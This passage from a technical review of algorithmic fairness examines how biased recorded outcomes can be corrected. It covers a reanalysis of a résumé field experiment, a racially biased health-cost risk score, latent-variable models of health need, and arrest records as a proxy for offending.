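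- **An auxiliary variable:** Z helps to predict the deserved decision, but among people with the same group, X and deserved decision, it does not affect the recorded one.

For any fixed value of X, group and Z form four combinations. Each has a true rate, a miss rate and a false record rate, which makes twelve unknowns, but the data contain only four recorded rates. Equal desert reduces the four true rates to two, leaving ten unknowns. One-sided errors set four of the eight error rates to zero, leaving six. The auxiliary variable reduces the other four error rates to two, so four unknowns remain for four equations.

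Equal desert is what Favier and colleagues call "We're All Equal", and Z is a feature that does not affect the errors. Assuming that the errors are one-sided then determines the two numbers that remained free in their framework.

Let τ₀ and τ₁ be the true rates for Z = 0 and Z = 1. Let α be the chance that a deserving member of group *b* receives a no, which Zhang and colleagues call discrimination, and β the chance that an undeserving member of group *a* receives a yes, which they call preferential treatment. With r_bz and r_az as the recorded rates,

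r_bz = τ_z × (1 − α)

1 − r_az = (1 − τ_z) × (1 − β)

Suppose the true rates are 0.2 and 0.5, discrimination is 0.4 and preferential treatment is 0.1. The recorded rates are then 0.12 and 0.30 in group *b*, and 0.28 and 0.55 in group *a*.

An analyst who sees only these four numbers can work backwards. Discrimination multiplies both of group *b*'s rates by the same factor, so it leaves their ratio unchanged, and τ₁ / τ₀ = 0.30 / 0.12 = 2.5. Preferential treatment does the same to the share of people in group *a* who receive a no, so (1 − τ₁) / (1 − τ₀) = 0.45 / 0.72 = 0.625. Only τ₀ = 0.2 and τ₁ = 0.5 satisfy both equations. Zhang and colleagues combine these steps in one formula:

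τ_z = r_bz × (r_a1 − r_a0) / (r_b1 × (1 − r_a0) − r_b0 × (1 − r_a1))

The denominator is 0.30 × 0.72 − 0.12 × 0.45 = 0.162. The numerator is 0.12 × 0.27 = 0.0324 for Z = 0 and 0.30 × 0.27 = 0.081 for Z = 1. Dividing each by the denominator gives 0.2 and 0.5 again. The original equations then give α = 0.4 and β = 0.1.

If the assumptions hold, group *a*'s recorded rate is at least as high as group *b*'s for each value of Z, and Z changes the recorded rates of both groups in the same direction. An analyst can check both conditions, but as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, data that meet them may still violate the assumptions.

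They also calculate that if the errors are not quite one-sided, and 5% of the undeserving members of group *b* receive a yes, the formula returns 0.27 and 0.54 instead of 0.2 and 0.5. In simulations, their 95% confidence interval for the overall share of wrong decisions contained the true value about 95% of the time when the assumptions held. It did so only about 84% of the time when 10% of decisions went wrong in each of the directions that the assumptions exclude. A larger sample made the problem slightly worse, because the interval became narrower around the wrong value.

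The simulations also show why accuracy on past decisions can mislead. When the assumptions held, their rule ranked a deserving person above an undeserving one about 80% of the time, compared with 60% for an ordinary model trained on the recorded decisions. But the ordinary model was better at predicting the recorded decisions.

### The résumé experiment

Zhang and colleagues apply their method to data from Bertrand and Mullainathan's *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, a field experiment from 2001 and 2002. Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago newspapers with 4,870 fictitious résumés. They randomly gave half of the résumés a white-sounding name, such as Emily Walsh, and half a Black-sounding name, such as Lakisha Washington. They classified each résumé as high or low quality. Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with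 white-sounding names and 6.45% of those with Black-sounding names.

In the reanalysis, Y is a callback, Y* is a deserved callback and Z is the quality of the résumé. X contains the city, the type of job and ten characteristics of the applicant, such as experience and education. Zhang and colleagues estimate that 1.61% of all résumés received a decision that differed from the deserved one (95% confidence interval: 0.85% to 2.36%).

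That figure follows from the assumptions and the gap in callbacks. Under equal desert and one-sided errors, every wrong decision widens the gap between the groups. Each group's names went on half of the résumés, so the share of wrong decisions must be half of the 3.20-point gap, or 1.60 percent. The auxiliary variable makes it possible to divide the gap into discrimination against Black applicants and preferential treatment of white ones.

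Here the estimate of preferential treatment is close to zero for nearly every résumé. The estimate of discrimination is also close to zero for many, but around 0.6 for a cluster of 100 to 200 résumés, nearly all for jobs as sales representatives. Zhang and colleagues suggest that such jobs leave more scope for discrimination because they involve a lot of customer contact.

The original experiment offers little support for this explanation. Bertrand and Mullainathan could not rule out that the racial gap was the same in every occupation, and the gap was no larger for jobs that required communication skills. Few résumés in any one occupation led to a callback, so a flexible model can easily find a cluster by chance.

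Zhang and colleagues also compare decision rules that would call back about the same number of people. Of the résumés with Black names that their own rule selects, an ordinary model trained on the callbacks rejects 65%, and a model that ignores the name rejects 34%. This fits Favier and colleagues' observation that hiding group membership can be reasonable if people with the same features deserve the same decision. But nobody knows which fictitious applicants deserved a callback, so the comparison shows how much the rules disagree, not which one is right.

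According to Zhang and colleagues, the predicted decisions and the share of wrong decisions change little if the assumptions are mildly or moderately wrong, but can change substantially if they are badly wrong. How well each assumption fits this experiment therefore matters.

### Are the errors one-sided?

In the experiment, 8.4% of employers called back more applicants with white names than with Black names, and 3.5% did the reverse. The 3.5% is consistent with the assumption, because an employer who received two résumés of each kind and treated them alike could still call back more Black applicants by chance.

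Kline and Walters (2020), in *Reasonable Doubt*, separate chance from discrimination by giving each job one callback probability for white names and another for Black names. They then find the smallest share of discriminating jobs that could explain the callbacks. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's data, at least 13% of jobs discriminated against Black applicants, while the minimum for discrimination against white applicants was zero. The data are compatible with one-sided errors, although a minimum of zero does not prove that no employer favoured Black names. In a later experiment with college graduates, the corresponding minimum was 15% but not statistically distinguishable from zero.

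These comparisons concern only how employers treated one group relative to the other. The assumption also requires that every white applicant who deserved a callback received one, but employers surely overlook some good applicants of every race. The formula cannot detect mistakes that affect both groups alike. In the diabetes example, doctors miss 10% of cases in group *a*. If there were no false diagnoses, the formula would give the recorded 27% as that group's true rate, which is three points too low.

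Mistakes in Black applicants' favour could matter more, because few applicants deserve a callback. If 1% of undeserving Black applicants received a callback, the formula would overstate the deserved rate by about one point or more, and the gap between the groups is only 3.2 points.

### Is quality a good auxiliary variable?

Zhang and colleagues argue that quality cannot affect discrimination, because employers never saw how the researchers had classified a résumé. But employers did see the features that the classification reflected, such as e-mail addresses, which appeared on 92% of the high-quality résumés and only 3% of the low-quality ones. Zhang and colleagues do not include e-mail addresses in their X. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's estimates, an e-mail address raised the chance of a callback by about 3 percentage points for white names and had almost no effect for Black names. If an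 e-mail address makes an applicant more deserving, employers seem to discriminate more when a résumé includes one, which the assumption rules out.

The callback rates point in the same direction:

| | Low quality | High quality | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| White names | 8.50% | 10.79% | 1.27 |
| Black names | 6.19% | 6.70% | 1.08 |

Under the three assumptions, quality should make at least as large a proportional difference for Black names as for white names. Discrimination reduces both Black rates by the same factor, which leaves their ratio unchanged, whereas preferential treatment adds undeserved callbacks to both white rates, which pulls their ratio towards 1. In the experiment, quality made a larger proportional difference for white names. Putting the four rates into the formula therefore gives an impossible preferential treatment rate of −19%, along with deserved callback rates of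 23% and 25%, far above even the white applicants' rates.

This casts doubt on the assumptions but does not refute them, because they need to hold only among résumés with the same X, and these rates combine all the résumés. The rates are also imprecise. If the rate for high-quality résumés with Black names were 7.5% instead of 6.7%, a difference well within sampling error, the formula would give 11% for low-quality résumés instead of 23%. The answer is very unstable when the auxiliary variable barely changes one group's recorded rates.

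Zhang and colleagues avoid impossible answers by using an estimation method that keeps every probability between 0 and 1. If the data favour a negative value for preferential treatment, the method returns a value near zero. This may partly explain why they find almost no preferential treatment, so the experiment is weak evidence that the gap comes mainly from discrimination against Black applicants rather than preference for white ones.

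### Does the deserved decision depend on the group?

Equal desert is the most important of the three assumptions because it determines whether a gap between similar people counts as an error. Suppose the records are perfectly accurate and the groups really differ, with true rates of 20% and 50% in group *b* and 30% and 60% in group *a*. These numbers pass all of Zhang and colleagues' checks. The formula then returns true rates of 22% and 56% for both groups, with 10% discrimination and 10% preferential treatment, although neither exists. The four recorded rates fit both explanations exactly, a real difference between the groups and biased records.

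An analyst who knows the true difference can correct for it. Zhang and colleagues extend the method to let the analyst specify how far the groups' deserved rates differ. They have in mind policies that deliberately give a disadvantaged group more support, but the same term can represent any difference. If the analyst enters 10 points here, the formula returns the correct rates and shows no unfairness, but the analyst has to get that figure from outside the data.

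Equal desert is unusually plausible in the résumé experiment. Bertrand and Mullainathan assigned names to the résumés at random, so the two groups of fictitious applicants had equally good résumés on average. If people deserve a callback for what is on their résumé, the two groups deserve callbacks at equal rates.

The argument is weaker if an applicant deserves a callback for how well they would do the job. Neumark (2012), in *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies*, addresses an earlier criticism of such experiments, that the groups may differ in how much their productivity varies in ways a résumé does not show. Suppose two groups with identical résumés have the same average productivity, with standard deviations of 10 and 12 points, and a job requires productivity at least 20 points above that average. About 2.3% of the first group and 4.8% of the second would qualify.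 An employer who knew this might prefer the more varied group, which could look like prejudice or hide it. Neumark shows that researchers can correct for this if the résumés vary in the applicants' qualifications.

Real applicants pose a larger problem, because nobody assigned them to groups at random. A bank's files may leave out things that affect repayment and differ between groups, such as help from relatives in a bad month. Equal desert then does not hold, and the method counts part of a real difference as discrimination.

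The opposite mistake is also possible if earlier discrimination has shaped the features. In *Systemic Discrimination*, Bohren, Hull and Imas (2022) give the example of discriminatory policing, which can leave equally qualified applicants with different criminal records, so that even a race-neutral hiring rule leads to unequal outcomes. In a field experiment on several rounds of hiring, Bohren and colleagues found that employers discriminated more against inexperienced workers, which made it harder for those workers to gain the experience that later employers rewarded.

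Suppose two groups of 1,000 equally able people apply for a job. Because of discrimination by earlier employers, 600 people in group *a* have experience and only 400 in group *b*. The new employer calls back 20% of experienced and 5% of inexperienced applicants, regardless of group, which makes 140 callbacks in group *a* and 110 in group *b*. If experience is one of the features, Zhang and colleagues' method finds no unfairness, because people with the same experience receive the same treatment. If the analyst leaves experience out, the method counts the whole gap as unfair, even if experienced people do the job better. The callback data cannot show which analysis is right, because that depends on whether applicants deserve the job for what they can do now or for what they could have done with an equal start.

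## Combining several imperfect measures of health need

The résumé experiment recorded only one outcome per applicant, whether they got a callback. Hospitals usually have several records of the same patient's health, such as diagnoses, blood tests and bills. All of these can be wrong, but often for different reasons, so researchers can check one against another. The best-known study of a biased proxy checked medical costs against other health records.

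### Health costs as a record of health need

American health systems run care management programmes that give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use commercial software to choose the patients. By industry estimates, health systems and other payers apply such tools to roughly 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studies one of the largest. The tool predicts a patient's total medical costs in the next year from a year of insurance claims, which include diagnoses, medicines and past costs but not race. The true outcome, Y*, is health need, and the recorded outcome, Y, is cost.

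The sample consisted of 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as white. All were insured primary care patients at one academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically selected patients whose scores were in the top 3% for the programme, and asked doctors to consider anyone in the top 45%.

The score predicted cost about equally well for Black and white patients. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. An auditor with only the bills would have found little wrong, but Obermeyer and colleagues also had the medical records. At the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes than white patients with the same score.

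Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, or $1,144 less after controlling for the specific illnesses. They had less surgery and saw fewer specialists, but had more emergency care and dialysis. Poor transport, inflexible jobs, distrust of doctors and discrimination by doctors could all contribute to the gap, but the study does not measure how much each matters. Whatever the cause, a model that predicts costs accurately will understate Black patients' need.

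The study's most quoted result is that removing the bias would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. This figure comes from a simulation that replaced white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it until the patients being swapped were equally ill. The simulation used patients' actual health, which isn't available when a model makes its predictions, and never replaced a Black patient with a sicker white one. It therefore measures the size of the disparity better than it predicts which patients a new model would select.

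Obermeyer and colleagues trained three models in the same way, each on a different outcome, and tested them on patients left out of the training data.

| Outcome the model learned to predict | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
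| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Training the model to predict chronic conditions instead of total costs nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected, without any fairness constraint. The new model selected fewer of the expensive patients and more of the ill ones, so whether it is better depends on the programme's purpose.

Doctors corrected little of the disparity. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. They would have made up 18.3% if the hospital had drawn the same number of patients at random from each band of scores, and 26.9% if it had chosen the patients with the worst predicted health in each band.

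The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and again found that Black patients had more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores, with an excess of 48,772 conditions. When the manufacturer and the researchers replaced cost with an index that combined cost and health, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

### What has happened since

In October 2019, New York's financial regulator and its health commissioner wrote to UnitedHealth Group about the product, which Government Technology identified as Impact Pro. They told the company to show that the algorithm was not racially discriminatory or to stop using it.

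Research has since concentrated on remedies. The review *Impact of Healthcare Algorithms on Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Health and Healthcare* found 58 relevant studies, of which 44 examined ways to reduce disparities and 17 examined how algorithms affect them. Three studies did both and are counted in each group.

*Guiding principles to address the impact of algorithm bias* uses the study's test as a definition, calling a healthcare algorithm unbiased if patients with the same score have the same basic needs. Applying this definition still requires a measure of need. Diagnosed chronic conditions measure need better than bills do, but they leave out conditions in patients who haven't seen a doctor.

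### How agreement among records can reveal something hidden

Instead of choosing one proxy, an analyst can treat need as a *latent variable*, a quantity that a model infers from several records it is thought to affect. These records are its *indicators*. If Y* is now a patient's degree of illness, a simple model for indicator number j is

Y_j = τ_j + λ_j × Y* + e_j

The intercept τ_j is the typical value of the indicator for somebody with Y* = 0. The loading λ_j is how strongly the indicator responds to illness, and e_j is the error. The crucial assumption is that errors in different indicators are unrelated. For example, a billing mistake raises a patient's recorded costs but not their blood sugar. Under this assumption, if patients with high costs also tend to have high blood sugar, the reason is illness, the only thing in the model that affects both.

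Suppose an analyst has three indicators, each rescaled to have a variance of 1, as does Y*. The calculation then has four steps:

1. Under the model, the correlation between two indicators is the product of their loadings.
2. In the data, the correlations are 0.48 between blood sugar and blood pressure, 0.40 between blood sugar and costs, and 0.30 between blood pressure and costs.
3. The squared loading of blood sugar is therefore 0.48 × 0.40 / 0.30 = 0.64, so its loading is 0.8. The other loadings are 0.48 / 0.8 = 0.6 for blood pressure and 0.40 / 0.8 = 0.5 for costs.
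4. Each patient's estimated illness is a weighted sum of the three records, with weights proportional to λ / (1 − λ²). Blood sugar counts about 2.4 times as much as blood pressure and 3.3 times as much as costs.

The estimate has a correlation of 0.85 with true illness, compared with 0.80 for blood sugar alone. With only two indicators, the analyst would have one correlation and could not determine both loadings from it without another assumption.

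The calculation estimates whatever the indicators have in common, which may not be the need for care. For example, a patient with cancer can need a lot of care but have normal blood sugar and blood pressure.

### At least one indicator must be comparable

Correlations within a group say nothing about whether one group's records are too low. For that, the analyst has to compare averages. If the loadings are the same in both groups, then for each indicator

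recorded gap = difference in intercepts + λ_j × true gap

Three indicators give three equations but four unknowns, which are the three intercept differences and the true gap. The table continues the example with invented gaps between group *b* and group *a*. A positive number means group *b* is more ill, or looks more ill in the record than it is.

| | Recorded gap | Error if the clinical measurements are comparable | Error if costs are comparable |
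|---|---|---|---|
| Blood sugar (loading 0.8) | 0.40 | 0 | 0.32 |
| Blood pressure (loading 0.6) | 0.30 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Costs (loading 0.5) | 0.05 | −0.20 | 0 |
| True gap in illness | | 0.5 | 0.1 |

Both accounts fit the data exactly. To choose between them, the analyst needs an *anchor*, an indicator with the same intercept and loading in both groups (measurement invariance). One anchor is enough to identify the true gap, but the analyst cannot use the data to test whether it is invariant. With two, the analyst can check whether they agree, as blood sugar and blood pressure do here. Their agreement supports the first account but does not prove it, because the two could share an error.

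### Eight indicators of health

*Achieving Fair Inference Using Error-Prone Outcomes* (Boeschoten, van Kesteren and colleagues, 2021) applied this approach to the hospital data, using the synthetic dataset that Obermeyer and colleagues had published in place of confidential patient records. In the model, a patient's race and features from the previous year predict latent health, which in turn determines eight indicators: total costs, avoidable costs, the number of active chronic conditions, and measures of blood pressure, diabetes, anaemia, kidney function and cholesterol.

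They estimated the model on half of the data and made predictions for the other half, entering every patient as Black, so two patients with the same features got the same score whatever their race. They compared the result with two scores based on costs alone. One imitated the commercial score, which they could not reproduce exactly, and the other added the same adjustment for race.

| Risk score | How many fewer chronic conditions white patients had than Black patients with the same score |
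|---|---|
| Imitation of the commercial score | 0.96 |
| Costs, adjusted for race | 0.58 |
| Latent health | 0.05 (95% confidence interval: −0.01 to 0.11) |

Adjusting the cost prediction for race removed less than half of the gap, because the model was still predicting cost instead of health. Using latent health removed nearly all of it. However, the number of chronic conditions is one of the eight indicators used to infer latent health, so a score built partly to predict it should do well on this test. A stricter test would use a measure of health that was not used to build the model.

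To test measurement invariance, Boeschoten and colleagues added a direct effect of race on costs to the model, which improved its fit by far more than chance would explain. Costs were an estimated 21.9% higher for White patients than for Black patients with the same latent health. They then repeated the test for each of the other indicators.

All eight indicators showed a statistically significant difference between the groups. This is a problem for the method, because testing each indicator assumes that the other seven are comparable. A few biased indicators could produce all eight differences. For example, if costs make Black patients look healthier than they are, the model overestimates their health, and an accurate blood test then appears to exaggerate their illness. The tests show that the eight indicators cannot all be comparable, but do not identify a trustworthy anchor.

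Boeschoten and colleagues conclude that allowing for these differences was not needed to make the risk score fairer. This holds for the gap in chronic conditions, but they report no numbers for other gaps. The model also treats the errors in total and avoidable costs as unrelated, although avoidable costs are part of total costs. An unusually expensive hospital stay raises both, which can lead the model to overestimate how ill the patient is.

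### Keeping or removing differences between groups

An analyst who doubts that the indicators are comparable across groups might fit a separate model for each group. Kraus and Kern test this option in *Measurement Modeling of Predictors and Outcomes in Algorithmic Fairness*. Their "group-overarching" model uses the same intercepts and loadings for everybody and preserves differences between groups. Their "group-specific" model estimates intercepts and loadings separately for each group and puts each group on its own scale, which gives both groups the same average.

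Suppose illness averages 50 points in group *a* and 60 in group *b*, with a standard deviation of 10 in each. If we standardize illness separately in each group, a patient with 60 points scores 1 in group *a* and 0 in group *b*. A patient in group *a* therefore looks sicker than an equally ill patient in group *b*.

Kraus and Kern simulated 61 datasets of 1,000 people each, with a gap in latent costs between two racial groups that ranged from zero to very large. They built latent scores for past costs, used as a predictor, and for current health, the outcome. When past costs were on group-specific scales, people with the same risk score had different health depending on their race, and this disparity grew with the gap in costs. Using the overarching model for both scores largely removed this disparity. The result was the same when they left costs out of the measure of current health.

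In a second set of simulations, the group-specific predictor also made predictions less accurate as the gap widened. When the disadvantaged group made up about 15% of the people, accuracy fell most for its members. With the overarching predictor, errors did not grow.

These results follow from the simulations' assumptions that the groups truly differ in costs, that costs affect health, and that every indicator has the same relation to the truth in both groups. Measurement invariance therefore holds, and a model that erases the gap discards correct information. If the gap came from errors in recording instead, an overarching model would preserve those errors. The simulations are good evidence against equalising groups by default, but they do not test the situation Obermeyer and colleagues found, where one group's costs understate its need.

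In the hospital data, the choice between the overarching and group-specific predictors made almost no difference. Kraus and Kern measured health with six indicators and left out costs. With the overarching predictor, the average squared error was 1.005 for Black patients and 0.575 for white patients, and the group-specific predictor raised both by less than half a percent. Black and white patients with the same risk score had similar cholesterol levels, kidney function and numbers of chronic diseases, but they still differed in blood sugar, blood pressure and anaemia. A single latent variable therefore probably does not capture every health difference between the groups.

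Analysts can also choose a model between these extremes that holds the measurement parameters of a few anchor indicators equal across groups and lets those of the other indicators differ. This corrects for bias in recorded costs without removing a real difference in illness between groups.

### When there is only one proxy

Some datasets contain only one measure of the outcome. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard, 2024) uses knowledge about how the outcome was recorded in place of additional measures. The analyst states this knowledge as a *prior*, a probability distribution for each unknown number in a Bayesian model, and then updates it with the data.

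Mikhaeil and colleagues use diabetes in the United States as one example. Earlier research estimated that 29% of people with diabetes who lack health insurance are undiagnosed, compared with 16% of those with insurance. In the model, each person has a hidden level of severity. A person has diabetes if this level is above zero, but is diagnosed only if it passes a higher threshold. That threshold is higher for uninsured people than for insured people. Mikhaeil and colleagues set the two diagnosis thresholds so that the model reproduces the 16% and 29%.

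This correction is more flexible than dividing everyone's risk by the same number. In the model, ignoring a small random term, doctors miss about 31% of diabetes cases among uninsured people with a 5% risk of the disease, but only 19% among those with a 50% risk. The model assumes this difference because people at high risk tend to have more severe disease, but the diagnoses alone cannot confirm the assumption.

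The researchers tested the model on a national health survey that had also measured participants' blood sugar, so they could tell who really had diabetes. Ordinary models trained on diagnoses underestimated the risk, and one that used insurance status as a feature underestimated it more for uninsured people. The measurement model's main benefit was better calibration, as its predictions closely matched the true rates for both insured and uninsured people. Its accuracy was only slightly higher, at 86.2%, compared with 85.8% for the ordinary models and 86.1% for a model trained on the true outcomes.

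The test conditions were favourable because the estimates of undiagnosed diabetes described American adults in almost the same years as the survey. A prior based on poorer information can introduce an error that more data will not remove. Mikhaeil and colleagues recommend a sensitivity analysis in such cases, in which the analyst varies the unknown numbers and reports how much the predictions change.

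### Equal measurement can still give unequal predictions

Even a perfect correction of group-dependent error would not make a score equally predictive in both groups. Millsap showed in 1997 that if the groups differ in the construct, a test can satisfy both measurement invariance and *prediction invariance* only in unusual cases. Prediction invariance means that people with the same test score have the same expected result later, such as university grades, whatever their group. Many psychologists had used it to define an unbiased test.

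The conflict arises because test scores contain random error. Suppose true ability averages 60 in group *a* and 50 in group *b*, with a standard deviation of 10 in both. A test adds random error with a standard deviation of 5, the same for everybody, so measurement invariance holds. The test's *reliability* r, the share of the variation in scores that comes from ability, is 100 / (100 + 25) = 0.8. If μ_A is the average ability in group A, the expected ability of somebody with score y is

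E(Y* | Y = y, A) = r × y + (1 − r) × μ_A

For a score of 60, this gives 60 in group *a* and 58 in group *b*. A score of 60 is well above group *b*'s average, so a member of group *b* who scores 60 is more likely to have been lucky than a member of group *a* who does. If grades depend only on ability, a single prediction rule based on scores will overpredict group *b*'s grades.

The test could satisfy prediction invariance only if it understated group *b*'s ability by 2.5 points. Borsboom, Romeijn and Wicherts (2008) therefore argue in *Measurement Invariance Versus Selection Invariance* that psychologists should define test bias by measurement invariance. They also suggest that the effect partly explains the common finding that minority students get lower grades than their test scores predict. Some researchers had taken this as evidence that the tests favour minorities.

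The same arithmetic applies to the hospital algorithm. Black patients in the sample had an average of 1.9 active chronic conditions, and white patients had 1.2. Even if a noisy score measured need equally well in both groups, Black patients would be sicker on average than white patients with the same score. The gap of 4.8 conditions against 3.8 at the same score therefore does not by itself prove that costs are a biased record of need.

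The costs of patients with the same number of conditions are stronger evidence. That number is also a noisy record of illness, so if noise were the only error, Black patients would be somewhat sicker at the same number and therefore cost more. They cost $1,801 less, and random error cannot explain a difference in that direction.

### The same conflict with a cut-off

Borsboom and colleagues also examine tests used to select people. They define *selection invariance* as equal true positive rates, equal true negative rates, and equal predictive values for acceptances and rejections. In the example above, suppose a college wants applicants whose ability is above 60 and admits everyone who scores above 60.

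| | Group *a* | Group *b* |
|---|---|---|
| Share admitted among suitable applicants | 85% | 78% |
| Share rejected among unsuitable applicants | 85% | 93% |
| Share suitable among those admitted | 85% | 67% |
| Share unsuitable among those rejected | 85% | 96% |

Two applicants with the same ability have the same chance of admission in either group, yet all four rates differ. Most of the suitable applicants in group *b* are only just above the cut-off, so a small error is enough to exclude them. Group *a* has more applicants far above the cut-off, and the test rarely misclassifies them. Borsboom and colleagues describe this as a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds at every level disappears in the combined data.

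The college could bring some of these rates closer by using different cut-offs, but then equally able applicants from different groups would have different chances of admission.

*Measurement Invariance, Selection Invariance, and Fair Selection Revisited* (Heesen and Romeijn, 2022) corrects errors in the original proofs and shows that the conflict between measurement invariance and selection invariance arises for a wide family of distributions, not only bell curves, provided that more able people are more likely to pass. If the groups also differ in how widely ability varies, the direction of some differences between them depends on where the cut-off lies.

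They also compare the result with better-known theorems from computer science, by Kleinberg and colleagues and by Chouldechova. Those theorems show that if two groups have equal true positive and true negative rates but different base rates, their predictive values must differ. Measurement invariance is a stronger requirement. It makes the chance of passing the same for both groups at every level of ability, so the true positive and true negative rates generally differ too.

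The guiding principles for healthcare algorithms require that patients with the same score have the same needs, but even a good measurement model does not guarantee this. A developer can come closer to meeting the requirement by including group membership in the prediction, as the formula for expected ability does, but patients with identical test results may then get different scores.

### What if all the indicators share the same bias?

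A latent-variable model can fail without any visible sign. People who rarely see a doctor have lower bills, fewer diagnoses and fewer prescriptions. These records agree partly because they all depend on access to care, so the model's estimate of health may partly reflect access instead.

Suppose blood sugar, blood pressure and costs, with the same loadings as before, now show gaps of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.25. All three gaps are consistent with a true gap of 0.5, but also with a true gap of 0.8 if each indicator understates group *b*'s illness by 0.3 times its loading. Both explanations predict the same data, so adding more indicators of the same kind would not reveal the error. The objection is therefore correct whenever all the indicators depend on the same faulty process.

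The problem is less serious when the indicators come from different processes. A laboratory result does not depend on what a hospital charges, so it can reveal a bias in costs, as it did for Obermeyer and colleagues. Laboratory results can still be missing for people who never visit the hospital. The survey that Mikhaeil and colleagues used avoids much of this missing data because it measured blood sugar in people with and without a diagnosis. A health system could do the same for a random sample of its members and use the results as an anchor for its routine records. Direct physical measurements can also be biased, as when pulse oximeters read too high for patients with dark skin, so the anchor needs its own check.

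## Bounding the truth about offences from arrest records

American courts use risk scores when deciding on pretrial detention, sentences and parole, and developers train and test these scores on later arrests. Y* is whether a defendant reoffends, and Y is whether the police arrest them for a new offence. A health system can test the blood of people who have no diagnosis, but courts have no comparable test to identify people who have committed a crime without being caught.

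An arrest depends on the police and the public as well as on the person's conduct. For a crime with a victim,

P(arrest | offence) = P(police learn of it | offence) × P(arrest | police learn of it)

The first factor depends mostly on whether victims and witnesses call the police, and the second on how hard the police look for a suspect and who helps them. Both can differ between groups that behave the same way. The police also sometimes arrest innocent people, which adds false records.

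The more offences a person commits, the more likely they are to have an arrest record. If each offence independently has a 20% chance of leading to an arrest, someone who commits five offences has a 1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67% chance of a record, compared with 20% for someone who commits one. Arrest records therefore miss a smaller share of reoffenders than of offences, and the people they miss are mostly those who offend rarely.

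### Arrests for violent offences

Many evaluations of risk scores count only arrests for violence, because the police have less discretion over serious crimes. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) checks whether such arrests are a fair proxy, using police records of about 3.5 million violent incidents in 16 American states between 2007 and 2016. Each incident had one victim and one offender, and the record gave the race of both as Black or white.

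These records leave out crimes that nobody reported. Fogliato, Kuchibhotla and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating the Likelihood of Arrest from Police Records*, accounted for these crimes using the National Crime Victimization Survey, which asks a sample of Americans about crimes against them and whether the police found out. They used the survey to estimate how likely the police are to learn of a crime with given characteristics. They then weighted police records from 2006 to 2015 so that, for example, a recorded robbery of a kind that victims report half the time counts as two robberies.

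| Share of offences that led to an arrest | Known to police: white offenders | Known to police: Black offenders | All offences, estimated: white offenders | All offences, estimated: Black offenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% | – | – |
| Rape (all sex offences in the last two columns) | 27% | 25% | 5% | 5% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% | 17% | 9% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% | 34% | 25% |
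| Simple assault | 57% | 43% | 22% | 18% |

The police learned of about half of the violent offences and made an arrest for about one in five. White offenders were more likely to be arrested for robbery and assault, the opposite of what many critics of risk scores would expect. For all offences together, the arrest rates were 21% and 17%, a small gap given their standard errors of 7 and 5 points. Both rates for sex offences were 5%, but their standard errors were about 20 points, so they are very weak evidence of equal treatment.

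Much of the gap in arrest rates comes from where people live. In Memphis, 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest, and 89% of the offenders were Black. In Nashville and its surroundings, 54% led to an arrest, and 57% of the offenders were Black. Within each of these areas, the police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates. But Memphis accounted for 51% of Tennessee's incidents with Black offenders and only 5% of those with white offenders, so Black offenders were less likely than white offenders to be arrested in the state as a whole. A risk score trained on statewide data would reflect this difference, while one trained and used only in Memphis would not.

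Fogliato and colleagues offer two explanations for the low arrest rates in places with many Black offenders. The police may put less effort into crimes against Black victims, or residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help them. The records do not show who cooperated, so they cannot be used to tell which explanation is right. Some police forces may also fail to submit incidents that ended without an arrest, which would make their arrest rates look too high.

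When Fogliato and colleagues compared crimes with similar characteristics, such as the victim's injuries and relationship to the offender, a clear racial difference remained only for robbery, where the odds of arrest were 23% higher for white offenders. For sex offences and both kinds of assault, the odds differed by less than 3%, and the differences were not statistically significant. Earlier studies of self-reported crimes by jail inmates and serious juvenile offenders also found no racial difference in the chance of arrest. However, some reviews of crimes known to the police conclude that Black suspects are more likely to be arrested.

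### Victims' reports compared with arrests

A simpler check compares the race of offenders, as victims describe them, with the race of the people arrested. *Race and Ethnicity of Violent Crime Offenders and Arrestees, 2018* (Beck, 2021) makes this comparison for the whole United States. Its figures leave out murder, and its "White" and "Black" categories exclude Hispanic people.

| Share of people | White | Black | Hispanic |
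|---|---|---|---|
| All violent crime: offenders, according to victims | 52% | 29% | 14% |
| All violent crime: offenders in incidents reported to police | 48% | 35% | 13% |
| All violent crime: people arrested | 46% | 33% | 18% |
| Serious violent crime: offenders, according to victims | 44% | 36% | 16% |
| Serious violent crime: offenders in incidents reported to police | 41% | 43% | 12% |
| Serious violent crime: people arrested | 39% | 36% | 21% |

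For serious violent crime (rape, robbery and aggravated assault), Beck found no statistically significant difference between offenders and arrestees in the share who were Black or white. But the survey could easily miss a moderate difference, since even the drop from 43% to 36% was not significant. Hispanic people made up a significantly larger share of arrestees than of offenders, but victims often do not know whether an attacker is Hispanic, which may explain some of that difference.

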